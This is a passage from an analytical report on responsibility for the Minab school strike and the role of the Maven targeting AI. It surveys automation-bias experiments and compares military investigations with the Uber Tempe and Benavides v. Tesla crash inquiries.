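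An indiscriminate attack is, roughly, one that the attacker does not or cannot direct at a specific military target. Launching one is a different crime from intentionally attacking civilians, which the Just Security article examined most closely. The article considered a court martial for dereliction of duty more realistic than a prosecution for intentionally attacking civilians, because a prosecutor would only have to show that a particular person had a duty to check or update the data and neglected it.

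The paper also expresses doubt that commanders would be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them about the wrong label. The alerts that CNN's sources described would not quite meet that condition. They warned that intelligence was old, which gave commanders a reason to check, but not that a school was on the list.

The mission had good evidence about the building but poor evidence about the decision to attack it. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that the report drew on satellite imagery, videos, photographs, experts, 75 documents from the Iranian government and interviews with 73 witnesses (UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026)). Those interviews were for the whole report, much of which concerns Iran's killing of protesters. The mission had no access to Iran. Shalev reports that it wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

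The mission could call the school "clearly identifiable" from public evidence, but it could not find out what American officers had seen on their screens. The UN's news summary, carried in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), does not mention AI. The mission also cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes, so its finding gives no court the power to demand the missing records.

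### A report that CENTCOM has held since April

The Pentagon assigned its investigation to a general from outside CENTCOM, whom it has not named. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and that CENTCOM has kept it since (Egypt Independent). On 19 May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). AP found in July that most of the work was complete and that CENTCOM was reviewing the findings. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right".

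On 13 July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked for the findings of the Pentagon's investigation within a week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The same month, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold the investigation report until after the midterm elections on 3 November (Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026; IBTimes UK, *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike*, 2026). As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

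The Defense Department took responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike in less than a month. Some delay at Minab is understandable, because several agencies and databases were involved. But CENTCOM's officers chose the coordinates, so the report CENTCOM has held for months is partly about its own conduct. The general's independence matters less if CENTCOM decides what to change or when anyone else may read the report.

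### Four ways AI might have contributed

People arguing about whether AI was to blame for Minab may be making any of four claims: that AI created the false entry, passed it on, moved so fast that people skipped their checks, or could have caught the mistake. The evidence for each claim is very different.

There is almost no evidence that AI created the false entry, and good evidence that it did not. The entry described the building as it was before the fence went up between 2013 and 2016, and the Pentagon did not start Maven's predecessor until 2017. Every detailed account, including Bloomberg's in September, traces the error to old intelligence. A program could conceivably have copied or renewed the entry later, but nobody has reported that.

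**There is fair evidence that AI passed the entry on.** Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, and Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). But a system involved in nearly every strike will also be involved in nearly every mistaken one, so Maven's involvement at Minab is only weak evidence that it contributed to the error.

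Just Security raises the more specific worry that Maven, if it took in old DIA labels without checking them, may have "laundered" the error by giving it "a false aura of analytical confidence". This is plausible, since an officer might question a line in a 1980s database more readily than the same line in a ranked list on a modern screen. To support it, an inquiry would need to find out what the recommendation looked like, whether it showed the age of the label, and whether officers challenged Maven's suggestions less often than they challenged older target files.

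It is also doubtful that the recommendation passes the but-for test. The base had probably been on an American list for years, and Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority. Planners working only from the old list would probably have attacked it anyway, with the same false label on the school. Maven could still count as a contributor under the NESS test. If planners would otherwise have left this minor base for a later day, the recommendation would more likely be a but-for cause of these deaths, because the school might have been empty by then.

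There is fair evidence that people skipped checks, but only weak evidence that AI's speed was the reason. CNN's sources blamed "expediency", and more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. O'Connor reports that former officials think the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use such systems to generate as many potential targets as possible.

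But the time available for checking this target did not depend on the pace of the strikes. The base was a fixed site, the attackers chose the day the war began, and the analyst's note was almost seven years old. If re-checking a site takes ten minutes, 1,000 sites take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. Harder sites would take longer, and planners may have been adding targets until the last day. Even so, commanders could probably have had the sites re-checked if they had wanted to.

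The staffing cuts that Bloomberg's sources listed could have had the same effect as faster software, because either one leaves less time for each target. Crootof's argument that the process matters more than the technology is strongest here. An inquiry could test the claim about speed by comparing how many fixed targets had a recent check in this campaign and in earlier ones with similar staff numbers but no Maven, but nobody has published those figures.

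There is strong evidence that software could have caught the mistake by detecting the school. Its fence and playground were visible in satellite images, and computer vision can compare images taken years apart. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target data with services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Machine learning may not have been necessary, because a simple link between the analyst's tool and the target database would have shown the 2019 note to the people developing targets.

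An automatic check of target coordinates against the no-strike list would have helped at Kunduz, where the hospital was on the list, but it might have failed at Minab. A former Pentagon official told AP that staff knew the list was out of date and that cuts had stopped his office's work on updating it. None of the accounts say whether the Minab school was on the list. If it was missing, the check would not have flagged it.

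It is less certain that a flag would have saved the children. A program that compares thousands of targets with public maps will also flag harmless differences, such as a misplaced shop or an old name, and nobody has published how many. Staff who are already ignoring warnings about old data might ignore these flags too.

Whether Maven's failure to flag the school counts as a contribution depends on what its users had reason to expect. If they knew it did not check the age of data, they were responsible for checking it themselves. If they believed it did, they may have taken the absence of a warning as clearance, which is a form of automation bias. Bloomberg's report that some staff expected a flag supports the second explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that alerts existed and officials ignored them.

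Both reports could be true if the alerts appeared in the target-development platform but did not carry over into Maven. One group of staff would then have dismissed a warning that the next group never saw, and the gap between the two programs would have contributed to the deaths. If Maven's users also saw the alerts, they overrode the software, so "overreliance on AI" wrongly describes what they did.

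## Experiments on how people use machine advice

Bloomberg's sources blamed the Minab strike partly on overreliance on AI, and Hawley found automation bias among the Patriot crews. Researchers have studied this behaviour in controlled experiments by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. The experiments show that people do rely too much on such advice, but the rates differ widely from task to task. No published experiment appears to have tested serving targeting staff on a real targeting system.

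### Missed events and wrong instructions in a simulated cockpit

Much of the later work builds on *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's report to NASA on the same research, *Automation*, gives fuller figures. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half also had a monitoring aid, a program that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

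The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls these misses errors of omission. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these wrong instructions on average, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six. Skitka calls these errors of commission.

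The aid still improved performance overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. According to the published abstract, the unaided students outperformed the others, which is true of the six events the aid missed but not of the whole task. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 93% of the aided students' misses on those six events would not have happened without the aid. This share is called the probability of necessity.

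The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so overestimating it was not why they followed it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

### Planning missile strikes

The Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that controllers can redirect in flight. In an early test of its planning display, 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia chose which missile to send to a new target. Each did the task once with the computer's ranked suggestions and once without. For half of them, the top suggestion was wrong because they had received intelligence that the algorithm could not use. An analyst who has read something that isn't in the database would be in the same position.

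The suggestions made the students faster, whether or not the suggestions were right. Students were not significantly more accurate overall with the suggestions, and they made significantly more mistakes when the suggestion was wrong. The designers left the suggestions out of the next prototype, which only listed the missiles that could reach the target.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested whether people use such tools more when they are short of time. They analysed data from 16 people, mostly from MIT, who matched missiles to missions and could call on an automatic planner. Everyone had five minutes, but in one of the two scenarios, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left.

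The odds of using the planner doubled in that scenario, although with so few participants the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.4. Greater use wasn't necessarily overreliance, because the planner always produced a valid plan, though rarely the best one, and the top score under time pressure came from someone who accepted its plan and then improved it. Similarly, if an inquiry found that staff used a targeting tool more on busy nights, that would not show that they had stopped checking its output.

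### Identifying aircraft in nine countries and at West Point

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers randomly described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong, and in some rounds they gave none.

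Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure includes changes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so it measures how much they relied on advice, not how often it misled them. They also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking an adviser's answer.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials where the advice was right. For trials with wrong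 advice, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

The cadets' military education may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more familiar. They were also much better at the task, answering 77% correctly during practice, compared with 52% for the civilians. The estimates adjust for skill, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but not for other differences between people who choose a military academy and those who don't. The cadets' 3.9% is also based on only 20 errors.

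### Random advice in a simulated drone war

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) gave participants no way to check their answers, whereas those in the aircraft test could compare the picture with a guide. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

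| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when it agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

An inquiry should be careful with these figures. Participants couldn't look at the marked image again, got no feedback on their performance, and had an average confidence of only about 55% in their first answers. It was reasonable for them to suppose that the robot might have seen better. They were also less likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. Holbrook and colleagues write that the task "bears no resemblance" to the way militaries identify threats.

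The experiment is better evidence about analysts who have nothing to check a recommendation against. An analyst whose file contains only a label and a score may depend on the machine as much as the participants did. But if the file contains a recent satellite image, how often the participants deferred is little guide to how often she would.

### Whether machines persuade more than people do

The experiments that included human advisers provide little evidence that people defer to machines more than to humans. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people followed a well-tested human analyst more often than a well-tested AI, and followed the AI more often only when both were still in testing. The West Point cadets treated human and AI advisers about equally.

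Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, found the same when people had known their adviser for much longer. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser, which helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. They then faced a hypothetical wartime choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. When their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human changed their answer.

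Of the 30 cadets who changed their minds, 28 changed again when they received the opposite advice. The experiment had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway. It also concerned a moral choice with no correct answer, so it measures how advice influenced the cadets, not whether it led them into error.

These results affect what an inquiry compares machine advice with in the but-for test. Suppose an officer approved a strike because a program had labelled a building a barracks. Without any label, she might have rejected the strike. But if a human analyst working from the same database would have given her the same label, she would probably have approved it anyway.

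### What makes people rely on advice more or less

Skitka's team also ran the cockpit simulation with 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Some received ordinary instructions, some were told they must verify the aid's output, and some were taught about errors of omission and commission. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights and made some accountable for their performance.

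| What changed | Effect | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Harder rounds, with less time or more of the aircraft hidden | About 3.5 percentage points more changed answers on AI advice | Horowitz and Kahn |
| An AI adviser described as extensively tested | About 2 points more changed answers | Horowitz and Kahn |
| The same description, given to cadets (AI and human advisers) | Changed answers rose from 4.6% to 8.5% | Kahn and colleagues |
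| Skill in practice rounds | More than 25% changed answers on AI advice with none right, 18% with all right | Horowitz and Kahn |
| Background in AI | 20% changed answers with the least, 25% with some, 16% with the most | Horowitz and Kahn |
| A second crew member | No significant effect | Skitka |
| "Verify" on the screen | No significant effect | Skitka |
| Training about the two kinds of error | Wrong instructions followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 of 6; no effect on missed events | Skitka |
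| Imposed accountability | No significant effect | Mosier and colleagues |

A second person and an on-screen reminder both failed to help in the cockpit simulation, though an inquiry into a mistaken strike might well recommend either. The result is consistent with CNN's report that staff ignored alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike. Telling people that they must check did not help much either. The pairs in the simulation shared one screen and one aid, so a second reviewer may be more useful if they reach their own judgement from separate evidence.

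Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had made them accountable. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or it may simply be more common among pilots who are already careful. It is therefore doubtful that the threat of punishment after a strike would make operators check more.

Explaining an AI's output does not reliably prevent misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase it, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that made users verify the output worked better. Kahn and colleagues also cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, so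 a good record can make a rare mistake harder to catch.

Language models may add to the problem, because they produce fluent text that a busy reader can accept without opening the documents behind it. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found in January that people using these models spent less and less time checking the results. If analysts behave the same way, an inquiry that sampled their work from the first week with a new tool would understate how much they relied on it a year later.

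### When people reject good advice

Operators can also make fatal errors by ignoring correct machine advice, as the gunship crew at Kunduz did. Experiments on this error are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, which would make this error far more common than following wrong advice.

That figure is probably much too high. The researchers counted participants as following advice only if they switched to it, and the number of trials matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. Participants whose first answer was already correct therefore seem to have been counted as rejecting advice they agreed with. The advice was right in about half of the rounds, so 44% of all rounds would mean that participants rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten. But the cadets got 77% of the practice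 aircraft right, so when the advice was correct, they would usually have had no need to change their answer.

In Boussemart's experiment, some participants refused to use the planner at all because they didn't know how it worked and thought they could do better by hand. The researchers had the impression that these people struggled most when the orders changed, but did not test this. A participant with long experience as a US Air Force officer accepted the computer's plan as good enough.

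The Vincennes shootdown shows how easily people can fit a real event to either bias. Crootof cites it as an example of automation bias, while Kahn and colleagues cite it as an example of people rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, but it did have the airliner's correct civil code and altitude.

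### How accurate the aids are

Whether an operator relied too much on an aid depends on how good the aid was. The published figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% overall for human analysts. No newer figure appears to be public, and the software has had more than two years to improve.

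At those rates, an analyst who accepted every identification would be right less often than one who ignored the software. But a single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error, missed objects and false identifications, and only false identifications put a civilian object on a target list. The figures also have little bearing on Minab, where the question was whether anyone had updated a building's label.

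A system's displayed confidence can be as misleading as its answers. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but displayed 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, said the program had been trained on the wrong data (Air Force Times). The West Point cadets followed advice almost twice as often when the researchers said the adviser was well tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but with a program like the Air Force's it would lead careful people into error.

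In an Air Force experiment in autumn 2025, AI tools from half a dozen companies outperformed American, Canadian and British personnel at part of the work of planning operations (Breaking Defense, 2026). The experiment compared the software with people, so it doesn't show how well people catch the software's mistakes.

Results from actual strikes would be even more useful, but they are hard to interpret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, examined early American use of targeting AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. This counts against claims that the technology had already made strikes safer, but it does not establish that the AI caused the increase, because commanders may also have changed how often they struck and what they targeted.

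### Whether student results apply to trained crews

A lawyer defending a targeting officer could object that most of these participants were students or online volunteers, who had little training and nothing at stake. The West Point results support the objection, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. Boussemart's team also warned that trained Navy planners might behave differently from the participants in its study.

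Training doesn't eliminate automation bias. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* describes an experiment in which flight crews received either automated cues or a paper checklist. When the cues were wrong, crews that received them talked less with each other before acting and made the wrong choice more often than crews with only the checklist. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, likewise concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

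The objection casts doubt on the rates but not on the existence of the effect. It would be unreasonable to tell a court that a targeting officer had a 65% chance of following a wrong instruction because that was the rate among students in a simulated cockpit, or to assume that professional training had made her immune. Pilots are not targeting staff, and West Point cadets have not yet served as officers, so an inquiry would learn more by testing people who do the job on the system they use.

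### What group results can say about one strike

People in the same situation behaved very differently in these experiments. In Skitka's first experiment, only one of the aided students followed none of the six wrong instructions, while 23% followed all of them. Even if targeting staff behaved exactly like those students, an investigator could not tell from the average how prone the person on duty that night was to following wrong advice.

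The aircraft and drone experiments also recorded each participant's own answer before showing the advice, so the researchers knew when the advice had changed that answer. An inquiry will rarely have such a record. If an officer sees a recommendation as soon as she opens a file, she gives no answer beforehand, and her approval looks the same whether she had good reasons of her own to agree or did not think about it at all.

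Investigators can still use the experiments to decide where to look. Approval rates are weak evidence by themselves. Suppose a program is right about 95 of every 100 targets it proposes. A perfect reviewer would approve 95 and a reviewer who never looked would approve 100, so investigators need to know how many of the five wrong proposals the reviewer stopped. Review times can reveal more. If the satellite image takes 30 seconds to load and the officer approved the target after 20, she approved it without seeing the image.

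Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An officer who sincerely recalls seeing confirmation in a file may likewise be mistaken, so investigators should compare her account with the file she had open.

An inquiry could also run its own experiment by giving the same file to 40 comparable officers who did not know about the strike, half with the program's recommendation and half without. If 18 of 20 approved the target with the recommendation and 17 of 20 without it, overreliance would be a poor explanation for the strike, and the fault would more likely lie in the file. If only 4 of 20 approved it without the recommendation, overreliance would be much more plausible. Even then, the officer in the real case might have approved the target without the recommendation.

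Even strong evidence that an officer deferred to the software would not show that she was at fault. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with the people who wrote them. The officers who described Lavender may have been following such procedures. An inquiry would need to see their orders to find out, because an experiment cannot show what those orders said.

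## Civil crash inquiries that had the machine's records

Military investigators rarely have records of both what a program was doing and where its user was looking at a given moment. Civilian investigators had both after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, the victims' lawyers spent years trying to get the car's data from its manufacturer, Tesla. In both cases a person was supposed to be supervising an automated system, and investigators had to decide how much the person and the system had each contributed to the crash.

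### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo hit and killed her. The ride company Uber had fitted the car with an experimental driving system and put an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. The table is based on the log and cabin video described in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

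| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | None | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Car at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and driving along the next lane | |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | |
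| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late to steer around; one-second pause begins |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Pause ends; alert sounds |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions each time it changed the object's label. It therefore kept predicting that Herzberg would stand still or travel along the next lane, although she was walking across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to pedestrians.

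Uber had programmed the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator got no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent a collision, not if it could only make one less severe.

The pause probably did less harm than the four seconds before it, when the software kept changing its label for Herzberg. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the pause began and would have had to brake at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in time. Uber had capped braking at 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. Under those limits, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to the low or mid thirties.

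The cabin video showed the operator looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. But the tablet's log recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. The video showed her putting a phone in the centre console before the drive, and a streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. Together, these records left little doubt that she had been looking at her phone, although none of them proved it alone.

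### Testing what would have prevented the crash

Because the car's inputs survived, engineers could test several but-for claims that the Patriot and Vincennes inquiries left to judgement.

| What changes | Who tested it, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operator watches the road | NTSB, from sight lines and braking tests | She has 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react, likely enough to prevent or soften the crash |
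| Volvo's own emergency braking is on | Volvo, by simulating 20 variations of Herzberg's walk | No collision in 17; impact below 10 mph in the other 3 |
| Car runs Uber's software from six months later | Uber, by simulating the crash again | Car brakes more than 4 seconds before the original impact; no collision |

Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, and both companies were testing their own products. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got a similar result on a closed track with a standard Volvo of the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

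The operator's inattention, the disabled braking and the software's handling of labels therefore all probably pass the but-for test. Each would have a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's scale, so the scale can't rank them.

### Why the board put the operator first

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that sets in when a system seldom fails. After these, it listed Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

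The report states no rule for this order, but its reasoning suggests one. Uber employed the operator to catch the mistakes that everyone expected experimental software to make, so her inattention was the failure of the last safeguard.

The same evidence could have supported naming Uber first. The report says people are very poor at monitoring automation, so Uber could have foreseen her inattention too. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two people to one. It rarely reviewed the cabin videos, although it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of both the system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", Uber's ineffective safety culture (IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019)).

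The data established what happened in each second, but they did not determine the order in which the board listed the causes. Putting the last safeguard first was a judgement about what people owed each other. The board's six recommendations follow a different order, and all went to Uber, Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator and an association of state vehicle officials.

### Benavides v. Tesla

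On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He had pressed the accelerator, overriding the system's 45 mph limit, and was travelling at 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car crossed a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

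Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that, moments after the crash, the car sent a "collision snapshot" to Tesla and marked its own copy for deletion. When a police investigator took the car's computer to a Tesla service centre, a technician told him the data were corrupted. Tesla said for years that it did not have the snapshot. In October 2024, a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the data in a copy of the computer's contents, along with confirmation that Tesla had received them. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. That is hard to reconcile with an Autopilot engineer's testimony that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the company's copy.

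The recovered data showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the parked Chevrolet. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the parties agreed that the car had also detected the stop sign and the edge of the road. The car gave no audible warning of these obstacles and never engaged its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the crash with only a visual alert.

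Tesla's lawyer said these data proved that McGee had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said they showed a failure to warn him. Less than two seconds is very little time for a driver who is looking at the floor. Tesla's better evidence was McGee's admission that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds before reaching it.

The detections also don't prove that the car should have braked. One of the plaintiffs' experts never firmly said that it should have, and the parties disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking. McGee had pressed the pedal no more than 20% of the way, which left Autopilot at least partly engaged. In a fatal Texas crash, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator fully and overridden Autopilot (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

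The plaintiffs used older records to make a broader argument. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use. Its manual said that Autosteer, the steering function, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a rural two-lane road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and monitored drivers better, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). But their experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and no log could show whether he would have been.

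In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages (IEN's *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million in Autopilot Crash*). The jury assigned percentages because a court has to divide the compensation, and they don't mean that Autopilot caused a third of the crash. Juries also don't publish their reasoning.

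The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the snapshot intentionally, but ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". If so, the award reflects how Tesla handled the evidence as well as how its car performed.

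In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). As of early December, the appeals court does not appear to have ruled.

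### How civil and military investigations compare

Civil investigators' advantage over military ones in having recorders is smaller for road crashes than for air crashes. Airliners must carry recorders, but no federal safety standard covered automated driving systems when Uber's car hit Herzberg. Uber recorded its sensor data largely to improve its software, and the data helped investigators much as the Aegis tapes helped the Vincennes inquiry. American commanders in 1991, however, chose not to attach recorders to their Patriots.

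Civil and military inquiries differ more clearly in their independence. The President nominates the NTSB's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms (NTSB), so they don't answer to the organisation they are investigating. At Kunduz, the general whose command carried out the strike ordered and approved the investigation. A civilian board can also examine a military crew. In January 2026 the NTSB met in public to decide the probable cause of a collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter over the Potomac River (Homendy (2026), in *Opening Remarks on the Investigaton into the Midair Collision*). That case involved a civil flight, so it doesn't show that such a board could get secret targeting data.

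Investigators' access to the manufacturer depends heavily on its cooperation. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were formal parties to the Tempe investigation, and Uber supplied the data and played them back for investigators. The NTSB could check the car's speed and movements against Volvo's separate recorders, but only Uber had recorded the labels. Tesla was less deferential after a fatal crash in 2018. It released crash information itself, reportedly to the NTSB's displeasure, and Elon Musk called the board "an advisory body" (Fortune (2018)). A commander who can order a unit to hand over its records may have better access to them than the Florida police had to Tesla's.

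The NTSB also publishes its reports, so outsiders can check its reasoning against the second-by-second log. Lawsuits are a less reliable source, because a settlement can keep the evidence out of court. Tesla turned down an offer to settle the Benavides case for $60 million (Fortune (2025)), and the plaintiffs say they rejected a confidential offer from Tesla. In September 2026 the company confidentially settled another fatal Autopilot case before a jury could hear it (IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026)). Military inquiries vary even more in how much they make public. The Pentagon published much of the Vincennes report but has not released the one on Minab.

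The US military and the NTSB both try to separate safety findings from liability. The military keeps its safety investigators' analysis secret, while the NTSB publishes its analysis and federal law bars anyone from using its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Secrecy is therefore not the only way to separate the two, though it may still encourage witnesses to speak freely. Their candour matters less when investigators have good records, as the Tempe operator's account of her phone shows.

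### Why a target file is harder to reconstruct

A car's log covers one machine and one operator for a few seconds. The false label on the Minab school went uncorrected through years of reviews before the strike, so even a perfect recording of the last officer's screen would have left out most of that history.

The Tempe log had a similar gap, because it didn't show why the operator was alone or why nobody had watched her videos. The NTSB learned about those decisions from interviews, policies and staff records, and it could not rerun them as Volvo and Uber had rerun the crash. It concluded that removing the second operator had increased the risk. That is plausible despite Skitka's finding that a second crew member didn't help, but nobody tested whether a second person would have saved Herzberg.

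## What a targeting system would have to record

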